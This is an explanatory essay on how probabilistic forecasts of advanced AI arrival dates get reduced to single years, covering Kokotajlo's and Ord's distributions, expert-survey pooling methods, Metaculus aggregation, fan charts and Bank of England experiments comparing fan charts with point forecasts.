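# Presenting AI forecasts so that they are not reduced to a single number

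## Why a forecast spread over decades gets quoted as one year

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each possible outcome instead of naming one outcome. Weather services forecast rain this way, and many central banks do something similar for inflation. AI forecasters usually try to predict a date, such as the year when AI systems will first match human experts at nearly all mental work, or do most jobs that people do from a computer. Nobody knows when this will happen, and most careful forecasters spread their probability over many years. Newspapers, politicians and sometimes the forecasters themselves then repeat the forecast as a single year.

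Forecasters use several formats to keep a forecast from being reduced to a single number. They draw the whole spread as a curve, put shaded bands around a line, plot a crowd's answers, attach conditions, write scenarios with more than one ending, or use a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" stands for a set range of probabilities. Researchers have mostly tested these formats on inflation, disease, weather and climate, so the results need some care when applied to AI. One real forecast is enough to explain the few statistical terms that the formats and experiments share.

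### One forecast and its parts

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's policy team in 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He publishes his probabilities for several milestones, including AI that at least matches the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces a 2026 version of that forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay about how to plan when the date is this uncertain.

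Kokotajlo gives some probability to 2026, some to 2027, and so on into the far future. These probabilities sum to 100% and together form a probability distribution. A point estimate replaces the distribution with a single figure. That figure could be the mode, which is the most likely year (here 2028), or the median, which has half the probability before it and half after (here 2030). His 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, the date by which he thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival, to the 90th. Here that is from 2027 to some point after 2050, and he thinks there is a 20% chance that the true date falls outside that range.

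A cumulative curve carries the same information in another form. For each date, it gives the probability that the event has already happened. Ord also splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, and adding up the terms yields several more points on the curve:

| Date | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| Some point in 2027 | 10% |
| 2028, the peak | 27% |
| January 2029, end of the current presidential term | 28% |
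| 2030 | 50% |
| January 2033, end of the next term | 63% |
| January 2037, end of the term after that | 76% |
| Some point after 2050 | 90% |

Between January 2029 and January 2033 the curve rises by almost nine points a year. Over the following four years it rises by about three points a year, and after that it takes more than a decade to rise another fourteen points. Statisticians call this shape right-skewed. It is natural for a forecast of when something will first happen, since the event cannot happen before today but can take arbitrarily long. Ord finds roughly the same shape, stretched by different amounts, in nearly every AI forecast he collects.

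### Why no single year sums it up

A symmetrical distribution with one peak has an obvious single-number summary, because its mode and median coincide, but a skewed distribution does not. The mode of Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives in that year or earlier. The mode also depends on whether one counts by year or by presidential term. His most likely year falls in the current term, but his most likely term is the next one, at 35% against 28% for the current one.

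The median does not have that defect, and Ord thinks it is often the better number to give, but on this graph it lies partway down the slope, where nothing makes it stand out. The mean would be worse than either, because a few very late dates pull it far to the right, and it has no finite value if the forecaster gives any probability to the event never happening.

Ord suspects that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean roughly three to five years. Counted from 2026, that is about 2029 to 2031, which falls within the next presidential term. Kokotajlo gives that entire term 35%, so this reading covers at most about a third of his probability. Ord imagines a policymaker who, after having the distribution explained properly, replies that Kokotajlo has no idea, because it could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a 1 in 5 chance that even this range is wrong. Ord admits that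 "no idea" undersells the forecast, but he still prefers it to "4 years".

The mode and the median are both reasonable summaries of a forecast, so one forecaster can appear to have made two predictions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes human researchers during 2027. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median therefore moved by about two and a half years, while the mode moved by one, judging by Ord's graph. Comparing the old mode with the new median gives an apparent delay of more than three years, and according to the group, the Washington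 Post made this comparison.

The group's website added to the confusion by displaying a third figure. The group's forecasts draw on a computer model with many uncertain inputs, and the site showed the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. This date can differ a good deal from the median date across many runs with randomly drawn inputs. Four newspapers, including the Post, compared the old mode with this figure. All three figures look the same in print because each is given as a year.

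### Ord's case for broad timelines

In AI forecasting, "timelines" means the time left until AI has transformative effects, and people usually argue over whether timelines are short or long. Ord thinks most people should keep a broad distribution rather than adopt either view. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. To settle on a narrow range, a person would have to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people on the other side are right.

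His second reason is that many individual forecasters have broad distributions. Every 80% interval in a set of forecasts that Epoch AI summarised in 2023 was at least fifty years wide. Ord's own distribution, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years. He adds that part of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. Those who worry about AI focus on the next few years because its arrival then would matter most, while more conservative commentators focus on the years that hold more of the probability, and both views are consistent with his distribution.

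The argument from disagreement depends on treating the rival experts as peers. Someone with good grounds for thinking that one camp has better evidence can reasonably hold a narrower view. New evidence can also move a broad distribution a long way, and Kokotajlo's has moved since Ord used it. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the medians for the same milestone forward by about a year and a half. In August, the project shortened its forecasts slightly again and made them conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 35–65%, mainly because of a report by the evaluation organisation METR on how fast Anthropic was progressing. The distribution in Ord's essay had put that chance somewhere between 10% and 27%. The added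 condition makes the comparison inexact, but the shift is large, so the figures in the table above illustrate the shape of a distribution and no longer represent what Kokotajlo believes.

Experts still disagree, though, so Ord's first reason has held up fairly well over the year. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued the same month that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI performs far worse on real work than such forecasts imply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the move towards earlier dates was in the right direction, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, an easier milestone than Kokotajlo's, at somewhat under 50%.

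The breadth of a forecast matters most for planning. The distribution in Ord's essay gives the milestone a 28% chance of coming in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. A planner who reduces this to the most likely outcome prepares for the next term and has a 65% chance of being wrong, since the milestone has a 28% chance of coming sooner and a 37% chance of coming later.

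The two errors have different consequences. If AI of this kind arrives in 2028, Ord expects the US president, leading companies and technology to be broadly the same as today. By 2035, the leading companies may have gone bust, public opinion may have turned, and China will have had thirteen years under export controls to build its own chip industry. A plan made for one of these situations may be useless in the other. Mowshowitz takes much the same view of plans based on the newer forecasts. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

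### What a single figure is good for

A single year is easy to remember and to pass on without a chart. It also helps people coordinate. A ministry, a funder and a laboratory that each hold a different distribution still need a common date for budgets and contracts, and an imperfect shared date may serve them better than several well-constructed distributions. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, described another benefit of being specific in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that working out one detailed course of events gives people definite hypotheses to examine, even when that course is unlikely, though vague claims are more likely to be true.

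Some decisions depend on only one number from a forecast. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless when it comes too late and otherwise keeps its full value, its expected value is 80% of what he would have calculated without considering AI. The rest of his distribution doesn't affect the result. (He notes separately that AI safety work may be worth more now, while few people do it.) Under the Kokotajlo distribution in the same essay, the chance of arrival within five years is about half, so the book would keep about half its value.

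The number needed here is the probability by a chosen date, which is one point on the cumulative curve. Ord's median of 2038 would not have given him the information he needed. The right date also depends on the decision, since a three-year project calls for an earlier one than a doctorate followed by a career. The case for a single figure is therefore good when the forecaster knows what the listener has to decide, but weaker for a published forecast, whose readers have many different deadlines.

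Ord puts some emphasis on another risk of publishing a single year. If that year passes without incident, the public may dismiss the forecasters and everyone associated with them, even if the forecasters had always thought a later date more likely.

### Four places where the spread is lost

A forecast can be reduced to a single number at four points between the forecaster and the public, and a format that helps at one point may do nothing at the others.

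Readers may misunderstand a forecast's central value by mistaking the mode for the median, or by coming away with a best guess that the forecaster never held. Researchers can test for this by asking readers for their own best guess and comparing it with the forecast.

A reader can get the centre of a forecast right without understanding its range. Ord's listener, for example, turns "4 years" into "three to five", which keeps the centre but loses almost everything else. Detecting this requires asking readers how early or late an outcome would have to be to surprise them, or how likely they think it is to fall outside a given interval.

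The third reason is that people leave out the uncertainty when they retell a forecast. In November 2025 Kokotajlo was describing his view as around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus commented on that change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, declaring that human-level AI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term. The distribution in Ord's essay gives that term a 28% probability. Marcus has his own reasons for doubting early arrival, but a later median does not justify ruling it out. Forecasters also sometimes leave out the uncertainty themselves. The full title of the November update by Lifland and colleagues says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027, while the text describes the arrival of one milestone as likely and gives 35–65% for another.

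The last point at which a range can be reduced to one year is the decision, because a person can understand the whole range and still act on a single date. Ord worries that ministers who hear that experts consider many dates credible will conclude that they may pick whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not, because experts find that outcome credible too. The mayor would pass any comprehension test, so researchers could detect this mistake only by studying what people choose, such as how much they spend on protection.

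Anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on a later judgement, may operate at the first two points. In a 1970s experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member states were African. People who had seen the wheel stop at 10 gave a median answer of 25%, and those who had seen 65 gave 45%, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A year in a headline is relevant to the forecast, so some pull from it is reasonable. But a reader who sees "2027" first may adjust too little on reaching the interval, leaving their best guess too close to 2027 or their range too narrow around it.

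Central bankers want the public's expectations of inflation to be "anchored", meaning that they stay close to the bank's forecast or target even after a jump in prices, because households and firms that expect stable prices help to keep them stable. A chart that pulls everyone towards its central line may therefore count as a success in a study of monetary policy but as a bias in a study of judgement. AI forecasters don't have the bankers' reason to want anchored expectations, since they have no target to defend and cannot steer the arrival date towards their median. Evidence that a bank has anchored expectations also does not show that its readers took in the range.

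## How AI forecasts are published as distributions, fan charts and crowd histograms

Hardly anyone has a complete probability distribution in mind for the arrival of advanced AI, but people can usually give two or three numbers. Somebody then has to turn those numbers into a curve, combine it with other people's curves and decide what goes at the top of the page. These choices determine how much of the spread readers see and which single figure is easiest to copy.

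### From three answers to a curve

The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), published on the group's website, reanalyses the 2023 results and proposes a different way to present them.

Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of three set dates, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked for the 50% date gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. The wording of the question therefore moved the 50% date by two decades.

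The survey's researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The gamma is a family of right-skewed curves with two adjustable parameters, and the researchers chose the values that minimized the sum of squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's. Two parameters can match two points exactly but generally not three. Adamczewski found that in the worst fits the curve matched two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point, so the fit kept the person's 50% date but lost part of the range. One respondent put the chance of arrival within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which almost eliminated the respondent's 10% chance of a later date.

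Adamczewski refitted the data with curves he designed to pass through all three points, but the survey's combined result barely changed because most of the original fits were acceptable. The method of combining the curves had a much larger effect.

### Combining several forecasters

The survey's researchers average vertically. For each year they take every respondent's probability that the milestone has arrived by then, and the mean of those probabilities is one point on the pooled curve. Three invented forecasters are enough to show the effect:

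| Forecaster | Probability by 2030 | Probability by 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 2030 |
| B | 20% | 55% | between 2038 and 2039 |
| C | 5% | 20% | after 2040 |
| Average of the three | 25% | about 52% | about 2039 |

The pooled curve is at 25% in 2030 and rises almost 27 points over the next ten years. If it rises steadily, it reaches 50% in about 2039, which is the pooled median. A report that quotes only that year leaves out the 25% chance of arrival before 2030, two-thirds of which comes from forecaster A.

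Averaging dates instead of probabilities works badly because a date can be arbitrarily late. The survey also asked when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The median answer for the number of years until a 50% chance of this was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

Another option is to take the median probability at each date. In the example, that is always forecaster B's, so the pooled curve would run from 20% in 2030 to 55% in 2040. This puts less probability before 2030 and after 2040 than averaging does. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the survey, where median pooling always produced a more concentrated distribution. He used it for his own summary graph, but said he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

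Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 10% and 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric result is about 3.2%. If the second forecast is 0.1% instead, the ordinary average hardly changes, while the geometric result drops to about 1%. The method fails on the survey data because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% forces the pooled probability to zero.

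### Disagreement and uncertainty

A pooled curve can be broad because the forecasters disagree, because each of them is unsure, or both. If A, B and C had all given 25% by 2030 and 52% by 2040, they would have agreed completely, but the pooled values for those dates would not have changed. The pooled curve could also have covered decades if each forecaster had been certain of a different year.

A histogram of point estimates has one entry per person, usually that person's median, so its width measures only disagreement. In the example, it has no entries before 2030, two in the following decade and one after 2040. A reader would correctly conclude that no median falls before 2030, but might wrongly infer that the group considers the milestone improbable before then.

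A histogram can avoid this if its bars show probability instead of numbers of forecasters. *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023) describes how academic teams used to submit flu forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention by dividing the possible outcomes into intervals, or bins, and assigning a probability to each. Averaging A, B and C bin by bin gives 25% before 2030, 27% from 2030 to 2040 and 48% later. Counting their medians gives 0%, 67% and 33% for the same periods. Both charts show bars over a scale of years, and only the label on the vertical axis distinguishes them. A journalist who quotes the tallest bar would write "after 2040" from the probability chart and "the 2030s" from the chart of medians.

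Drawing the individual distributions on top of one another shows both kinds of spread. In his essay for Forethought, Ord reproduces a 2023 graph that does this with transparent shading. It shows when Kokotajlo, Erdil and another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, expected AI to be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but much of their probability fell in the same years. Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast for a reader to adopt. Overlaying every curve doesn't work for thousands of people, so the AI Impacts survey plotted a few dozen randomly chosen curves behind the average.

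The survey's graphs also had a narrow, easily misread band around the average curve. The band was a 95% confidence interval for the average, showing roughly how far the average might have moved with a different sample of experts. It was narrow because the survey had thousands of respondents. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole plot.

Adamczewski replaces the confidence interval with a band for the middle half of respondents, and this is the change he is most confident about. For 2048, the band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation. He concedes that some of this width comes from different wordings of the question rather than from differences between people. The answers to the occupations question, however, are strong evidence of real polarisation. For 2080 and 2100, they form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an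 average in between describes the opinion of very few respondents.

### What Metaculus collects and what it shows first

Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its members' forecasts, enter a whole distribution. According to the Metaculus FAQ, a user answering a "when" question moves one slider to place the peak of a curve and others to change its shape. The user can combine up to five bell-shaped curves and give each a weight. Someone who expects AI either very soon or only after a long stagnation can therefore enter a forecast with two peaks.

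The user can view the result as a density or as a cumulative curve. On a density curve, the area between two dates is the probability that the event falls between them. The height at any one date is not a probability, but the peak stands out most, so the mode is the natural figure to quote. On a cumulative curve, most readers will look for the date at which the probability reaches 50%. Switching views can therefore change the quoted year even though the forecast is the same.

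Metaculus calculates its Community Prediction from each user's latest forecast, giving newer forecasts more weight. The weight of the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, is proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest hundred would then carry about 70% of the total weight, so the published number of forecasters overstates how many people determine the result. The site also withdraws a forecast automatically after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the user has changed this setting or renewed the forecast. For a question open from 2020 to 2199, that is almost 18 years.

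The Metaculus FAQ describes the Community Prediction as a recency-weighted median of users' forecasts, but doesn't explain how the site combines whole distributions over dates. This omission matters because averaging and median pooling can produce curves of different widths. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones.

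Metaculus has not always shown a range beside its median forecast. In August 2025, the page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was headed by a median of July 2032 and a range from 28 November 2027 to December 2041. By late October 2025 the site had a different layout, and the page for an easier milestone, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened with "Current estimate 17 Oct 2027" and no range. Further down that page, a link to the harder question still included its range. Metaculus has also printed ranges in its lists of questions, one of which gave the easier milestone as 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 – 1 November 2029). On this evidence, someone browsing the site would have seen the spread, but someone who opened the October page to check a figure would first have seen a single date.

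The ranges in brackets run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the crowd sees a 50% chance that the true date will fall outside a given range. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before the end of November 2027. A reader used to 80% or 95% intervals would take the range to imply a much smaller chance.

Some users object to using the median for forecasts of quantities. The post *Metaculus and medians* examined a question about monkeypox infections. The site showed a median of roughly 250,000, but the mean of the same distribution was about 1.7 million, because the crowd gave some probability to a very large outbreak. Anyone planning vaccine supplies would want to know about that possibility. The post acknowledges that medians have an advantage, because a few users entering absurd values cannot distort them. The objection also applies to AI forecasts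 of losses or casualties, where rare large outcomes may account for most of the expected harm, but it does not apply well to arrival dates, because dates in the remote future dominate the mean.

### Fan charts

A fan chart needs a quantity that has a value at every date, such as the best score on a test or the computing power used to train the largest model. The forecaster makes a separate distribution for each future date. To draw an 80% band, the forecaster joins the 10th percentiles for all the dates into a lower edge and the 90th percentiles into an upper edge, then shades the space between them. Narrower bands inside it have darker shades. The bands usually widen to the right because the distant future is harder to predict.

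Metaculus question groups can supply the forecasts for a fan chart, since a group can put the same question for several dates on one page. The Metaculus FAQ recommends them as an easy way to forecast wider distributions for later dates. The site treats each question in a group as independent, with its own forecasts and score.

An 80% band on a fan chart has an 80% chance of containing the quantity at any one date. The chance that the quantity stays inside the band at every date is usually lower and never higher. If the chart covers ten years and the errors in different years were unrelated, that chance would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. AI capabilities build on earlier capabilities, so a forecast that is too low one year will probably be too low the next, and the true chance will be well above 11%. To make an 80% band for the whole path, a forecaster has to simulate many complete paths and widen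 the band until 80% of them stay inside it throughout.

Similarly, the upper edge joins the 90th percentiles of separate distributions, so it does not represent a "fast progress" scenario. A world ahead of the forecast in 2028 may have fallen back towards the middle by 2032. The central line looks smooth, but it is not a prediction of smooth progress.

An arrival date doesn't fit this format because it is one unknown number, with no separate value to plot for each year. But a fan chart can be converted into a forecast of an arrival date. Suppose the fan shows the best score so far on some test, and a score of 90 counts as expert level. If the upper edge of the 80% band reaches 90 in 2028, there is a 10% chance that AI will have reached expert level by then. If the central line reaches 90 in 2031 and the lower edge reaches it in 2040, the probabilities for those years are 50% and 90%. These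 are three points on a cumulative curve for the arrival date. The conversion is exact only for a measure that cannot fall, such as the best score so far, and it assumes that a score of 90 really amounts to expert ability, which may be in doubt.

Several charts of AI timelines look like fan charts but show something else. Adamczewski's graph has a line inside a shaded area, but its vertical axis shows the probability of arrival, and the shading covers the middle half of the experts' opinions. Ord reproduces a chart by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which shows the average Metaculus forecast falling from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Its horizontal axis is the date people made the forecast, so it shows how opinion changed and has no bands for the future.

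Readers can still reduce a fan chart to a single number by quoting the value of its central line at the last date. If the chart also marks a threshold such as "human level", they will probably quote the year in which the central line crosses it instead.

### Two, three or five numbers

Most reports of a forecast have no room for a graph, so Adamczewski wrote some short substitutes. He assumed that one headline result would spread further than any other, whatever the researchers did. The survey's researchers had published separate medians for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116), and he thought this mainly let writers choose the one they preferred. In a small check of papers citing the survey, he found seven that quoted either median, and six of them gave only the one for tasks.

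He combined the two questions, which moved the median to 2073, then recommended leaving the median out. In his concise version, the surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. A longer version adds the range of opinion among the experts at each date. The answers date from 2023, so the years here illustrate the wording rather than what researchers now believe. No respondent answered a question about 2048 or 2103; both dates come from the fitted and pooled curves.

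Two points on the curve show how slowly the probability accumulates, which a median cannot. They also make it harder to quote one year without noticing that the other has been dropped. But a hurried writer can still report, accurately, that experts consider full automation unlikely before 2048 and leave out the later date. Adamczewski's shortest version is easier to misread because it omits the percentages and gives only the range 2048 to 2103 as the period when full automation is most likely to become feasible. A reader could easily take 2048 as the earliest possible date, when the pooled forecast gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible sooner.

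Another proposal is to publish the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, or to add the 5th and 95th. American colleges already report the middle half of their students' test scores, and applicants seem to manage with this format. For the Kokotajlo distribution in Ord's essay, the three numbers would be roughly 2028, 2030 and 2036. They show the skew, since the 75th percentile is six years after the median and the 25th is only two years before it. The drawback is that this brings back the median, which is the obvious number to pick because it is in the middle. Many people outside technical fields may also find three dates more confusing than two.

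Five numbers show more about the extremes, but forecasters often have little basis for estimating them. In the AI Impacts survey's fixed-probability questions, researchers asked only for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Any published 5% or 95% date would therefore depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and the gamma curves fitted worst at the ends.

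## Experiments that compare fan charts and ranges with a single figure

Economists have run the most direct tests of whether readers take in a range presented in a chart or sentence. They show one group an inflation forecast as a single figure and another group the same figure with a band or interval around it, then compare what the two groups believe. Because both groups see the central figure, these experiments test the effect of adding a range to it.

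### Reading six kinds of chart

The most detailed study is *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments on the British public. The Bank of England published it as a working paper in July 2026, after a review by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, had advised the Bank to drop its fan charts.

In the first experiment, 300 members of the public and 75 experts looked at inflation forecasts for imaginary economies and earned a bonus for correct answers. The experts included economics PhD students, financial journalists, people working in financial markets and central bank staff. Everyone completed five rounds, but judging by the number of answers in the results, only about three of each person's rounds used the six formats that the paper reports. Each format therefore had about 150 readers from the public and fewer than 40 experts.

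The simplest format was a line of point forecasts. The fan chart added 70% and 90% bands around that line, and the range chart added two dotted lines that enclosed 99% of outcomes. In the box-and-whisker plot, a box covered the middle 50% of outcomes and thin lines extended to 99%. The dot plot showed the most likely figure from each of nine forecasters. The speedometer was a dial whose needle pointed to the most likely figure, with probabilities printed on coloured segments.

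The estimates for the public were as follows:

| Format | Ease of reading (1–7) | Found the most likely value | Knew that outcomes near it were likelier | Gave the right probability for a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | 54% | under 1% |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 60% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | 60% | under 1% |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 59% | 42% |
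| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 65% | 42% |

About 80% of the public and over 95% of the experts found the most likely value, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant. On this evidence, adding a band did not make the central figure harder to read. But the task was fairly easy. The researchers explained in a caption what the central line meant, and they generated the data with symmetrical random shocks, so readers could not confuse the mode with the median.

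The last column exaggerates the fan chart's advantage over a point forecast. A bare line doesn't show probabilities, so the correct answer for a point forecast was "cannot tell". Nearly all the experts chose that answer, yet the corresponding estimate for experts is also zero, so the score counts only people who extracted a probability. The rise from almost nothing to 50% is therefore partly due to the fan chart containing information that a line doesn't. Comparing the formats that do contain probabilities is more useful, and among those the fan chart did better than the box plot and the speedometer. Even with a fan chart, half the public and about a fifth of the experts got the question wrong, although they only had to pick a broad bracket such as 50–74%.

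The mistakes people made with the bare line are better evidence for publishing a spread. More than three-quarters of the public gave a definite probability for a range, though the chart offered no basis for one. When the researchers asked how much uncertainty the line showed, half the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, and the other half saw little uncertainty. Apparently, many readers who see only a point estimate don't supply a sensible spread of their own but take the missing range as a sign that the forecast is fairly certain.

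Dot plots caused a similar mistake. They show how far forecasters disagree about the most likely outcome, but many people, including some experts, took closely spaced dots to mean that there was little uncertainty about the outcome itself. A histogram of AI researchers' median dates also shows only how far the forecasters disagree, and this result suggests that labelling the axis will not be enough to prevent the same misreading.

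One question tested whether participants misread the forecast as certain. They completed a sentence about inflation over the forecast period by choosing between phrases such as "will definitely increase" and "is most likely to increase". About 70% chose correctly with the point forecast and 68% with the fan chart. The fan chart's shading helped people work out probabilities, but no format was reliably better than the point forecast at getting them to describe the outcome as likely rather than certain.

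McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart performed best overall, taking into account how easy people found each chart to read. On the paper's combined accuracy scores, the speedometer was slightly ahead among the public, with 0.73 against 0.71 for the fan chart when the central value and the uncertainty counted equally. However, people found the speedometer the hardest format to read, and the experts rated it 3.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for the fan chart.

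### Following beliefs after a forecast misses

The second experiment compared point forecasts with fan charts over several steps. The paper's abstract gives the sample as 1,600 participants, but the tables contain 1,598 observations and every participant completed two runs. An analysis of the first run alone has 799 observations, so the true number of people was about 800. In one run a participant saw point forecasts, and in the other a fan chart. Each run had four stages:

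- At stage A, participants saw twelve years of inflation figures with the central bank's past forecasts. They then forecast inflation for years 0, 1 and 2, and gave a range for each year that they thought would almost certainly contain the true value.
- At stage B, they saw the bank's own forecasts for the three years and could revise their answers. The bank's forecast came as a point, as a fan with a 70% band or as a fan with a 90% band.
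- At stage C, they learned what inflation had been in year 0. It differed from the bank's forecast by a small or large amount, upwards or downwards, at random. They then revised their forecasts for years 1 and 2.
- At stage D, the bank updated its forecast in the same format as before, and participants made their final revisions.

The economy was a computer model, so the researchers had complete control over the quality of the forecasts. The bank's forecasts were the best possible given the available information, and its 90% bands contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and for ranges that contained the outcome, with more for narrower ranges.

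The first measure was the size of the gap between a participant's forecast and the bank's. Economists treat a small gap as a sign of anchored expectations. At stage A, 65% of the forecasts for year 2 were within half a percentage point of the bank's. The share rose to 90% after participants saw the bank's forecast, fell back to 65% when the year 0 forecast turned out to be wrong, and recovered to 84% after the update.

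The next table shows how much further people were from the bank's year 2 forecast after seeing a fan chart than after seeing a point forecast. A negative number means they were closer after the fan chart. "Unclear" marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The paper calls an error "unlucky" if it moves inflation away from the bank's year 2 forecast.

| Point in the experiment | Both runs (percentage points) | First run only (percentage points) |
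|---|---|---|
| Stage B, after seeing the forecast | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Stage C, all errors together | −0.01 (unclear) | +0.02 (unclear) |
| Stage C, unlucky errors | −0.05 | 0.00 (unclear) |
| Stage C, large unlucky errors | −0.12 | −0.06 (unclear) |
| Stage C, large unlucky errors upwards | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Stage D, all errors together | +0.01 (unclear) | +0.04 (unclear) |

At stage B, people's forecasts were on average roughly 0.28 points from the bank's after a point forecast and 0.31 after a fan chart, a tiny difference. The width of the band had almost no effect on this result. It offers some reassurance to central bankers who worry that a fan chart will stop people from noticing the main forecast.

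The fan chart mattered much more after the most damaging errors, in which inflation came out far above the forecast and moved away from the bank's year 2 figure. Compared with other errors, these added about 0.29 points to the distance among people who had seen point forecasts, and almost nothing among those who had seen a fan chart. The researchers describe the fan chart as an insurance policy for the bank's credibility, because people who know in advance that a forecast may miss have less reason to abandon the forecaster when it does. This is plausible, but the experiment measured people's forecasts and not their trust in the bank. People who had seen the fan chart might simply have treated the surprise as ordinary variation.

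The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Participants who see a fan chart in the first run may imagine a band around the point forecast in the second, which would make the two formats harder to compare. Using only the first run avoids this problem but discards half the data, and it reduces the estimated protection after the worst errors from 0.25 to 0.15 points. In their conclusion, McMahon and colleagues put the initial disadvantage of a fan chart at about 0.05 points and its later benefit at about 0.26, a ratio of roughly five. The corresponding figures are 0.031 and 0.253 in the main table, a ratio of about eight, and 0.051 and 0.151 in the first run, a ratio of three.

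These ratios apply only to the worst errors. Across all kinds of error, the fan chart had no detectable effect at stage C. The researchers argue that the fan chart's protection is probably worth its drawbacks even if large unlucky errors are rare, but the average result neither confirms nor rules this out. They also write that the protection lasts into stage D, but none of the estimates for unlucky errors at that stage is statistically significant. Once the bank had issued a new forecast, people returned to it to about the same extent whichever format they had seen.

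### How much people widened their own ranges

The second measure was the width of the participant's own range divided by the interquartile range of past inflation (the span of the middle half of the historical figures). That span was 1.25 percentage points, so someone who gave a range of 1% to 2% scored 0.8.

At stage B, the baseline score was 0.79, equivalent to a range about one point wide. Fan charts raised the score by 0.055, or 5.5% of the interquartile range. A 90% band raised it by 0.097, while the estimated increase for a 70% band was 0.013 and could easily have been zero. People who saw a 90% band gave a range about 1.1 points wide. The effect was smaller at the later stages, at 0.035 after the error and 0.041 after the update.

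McMahon and colleagues conclude that the public is overconfident and that people learn more realistic ranges from fan charts. Their benchmark, the interquartile range of past inflation, is lenient. Half of past inflation figures fell outside it, but participants were supposed to choose a range that almost certainly contained the true value. If inflation followed a bell curve, a 90% range would be about 2.4 times as wide as the interquartile range, or roughly three percentage points. By that standard, people who had just seen a 90% band gave ranges about a third as wide as they should have been.

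Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design. Participants earned more for a narrower range, and the form was pre-filled with a range of 1.4 points. Many people accepted this default at stage A and then reduced it after seeing the bank's forecast. Ranges generally narrowed between stages A and B, so a fan chart may mainly have limited how much more certain an official forecast made people.

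### A laboratory economy

An earlier experiment was less favourable to density forecasts, which include a probability distribution or band. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) put 245 people into small artificial economies. Rholes also co-wrote the Bank of England paper. Participants predicted inflation one and two periods ahead, in two sequences of 30 periods each. Some received no forecast from the automated central bank, some received a point forecast, and some received the same point forecast inside a band of one standard deviation on either side.

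In half of the sessions, participants were in groups of seven, and the group's median forecasts helped to determine what inflation would be:

inflation now = 1.54 × expected inflation next period − 0.58 × expected inflation in two periods + 0.08 × demand shock

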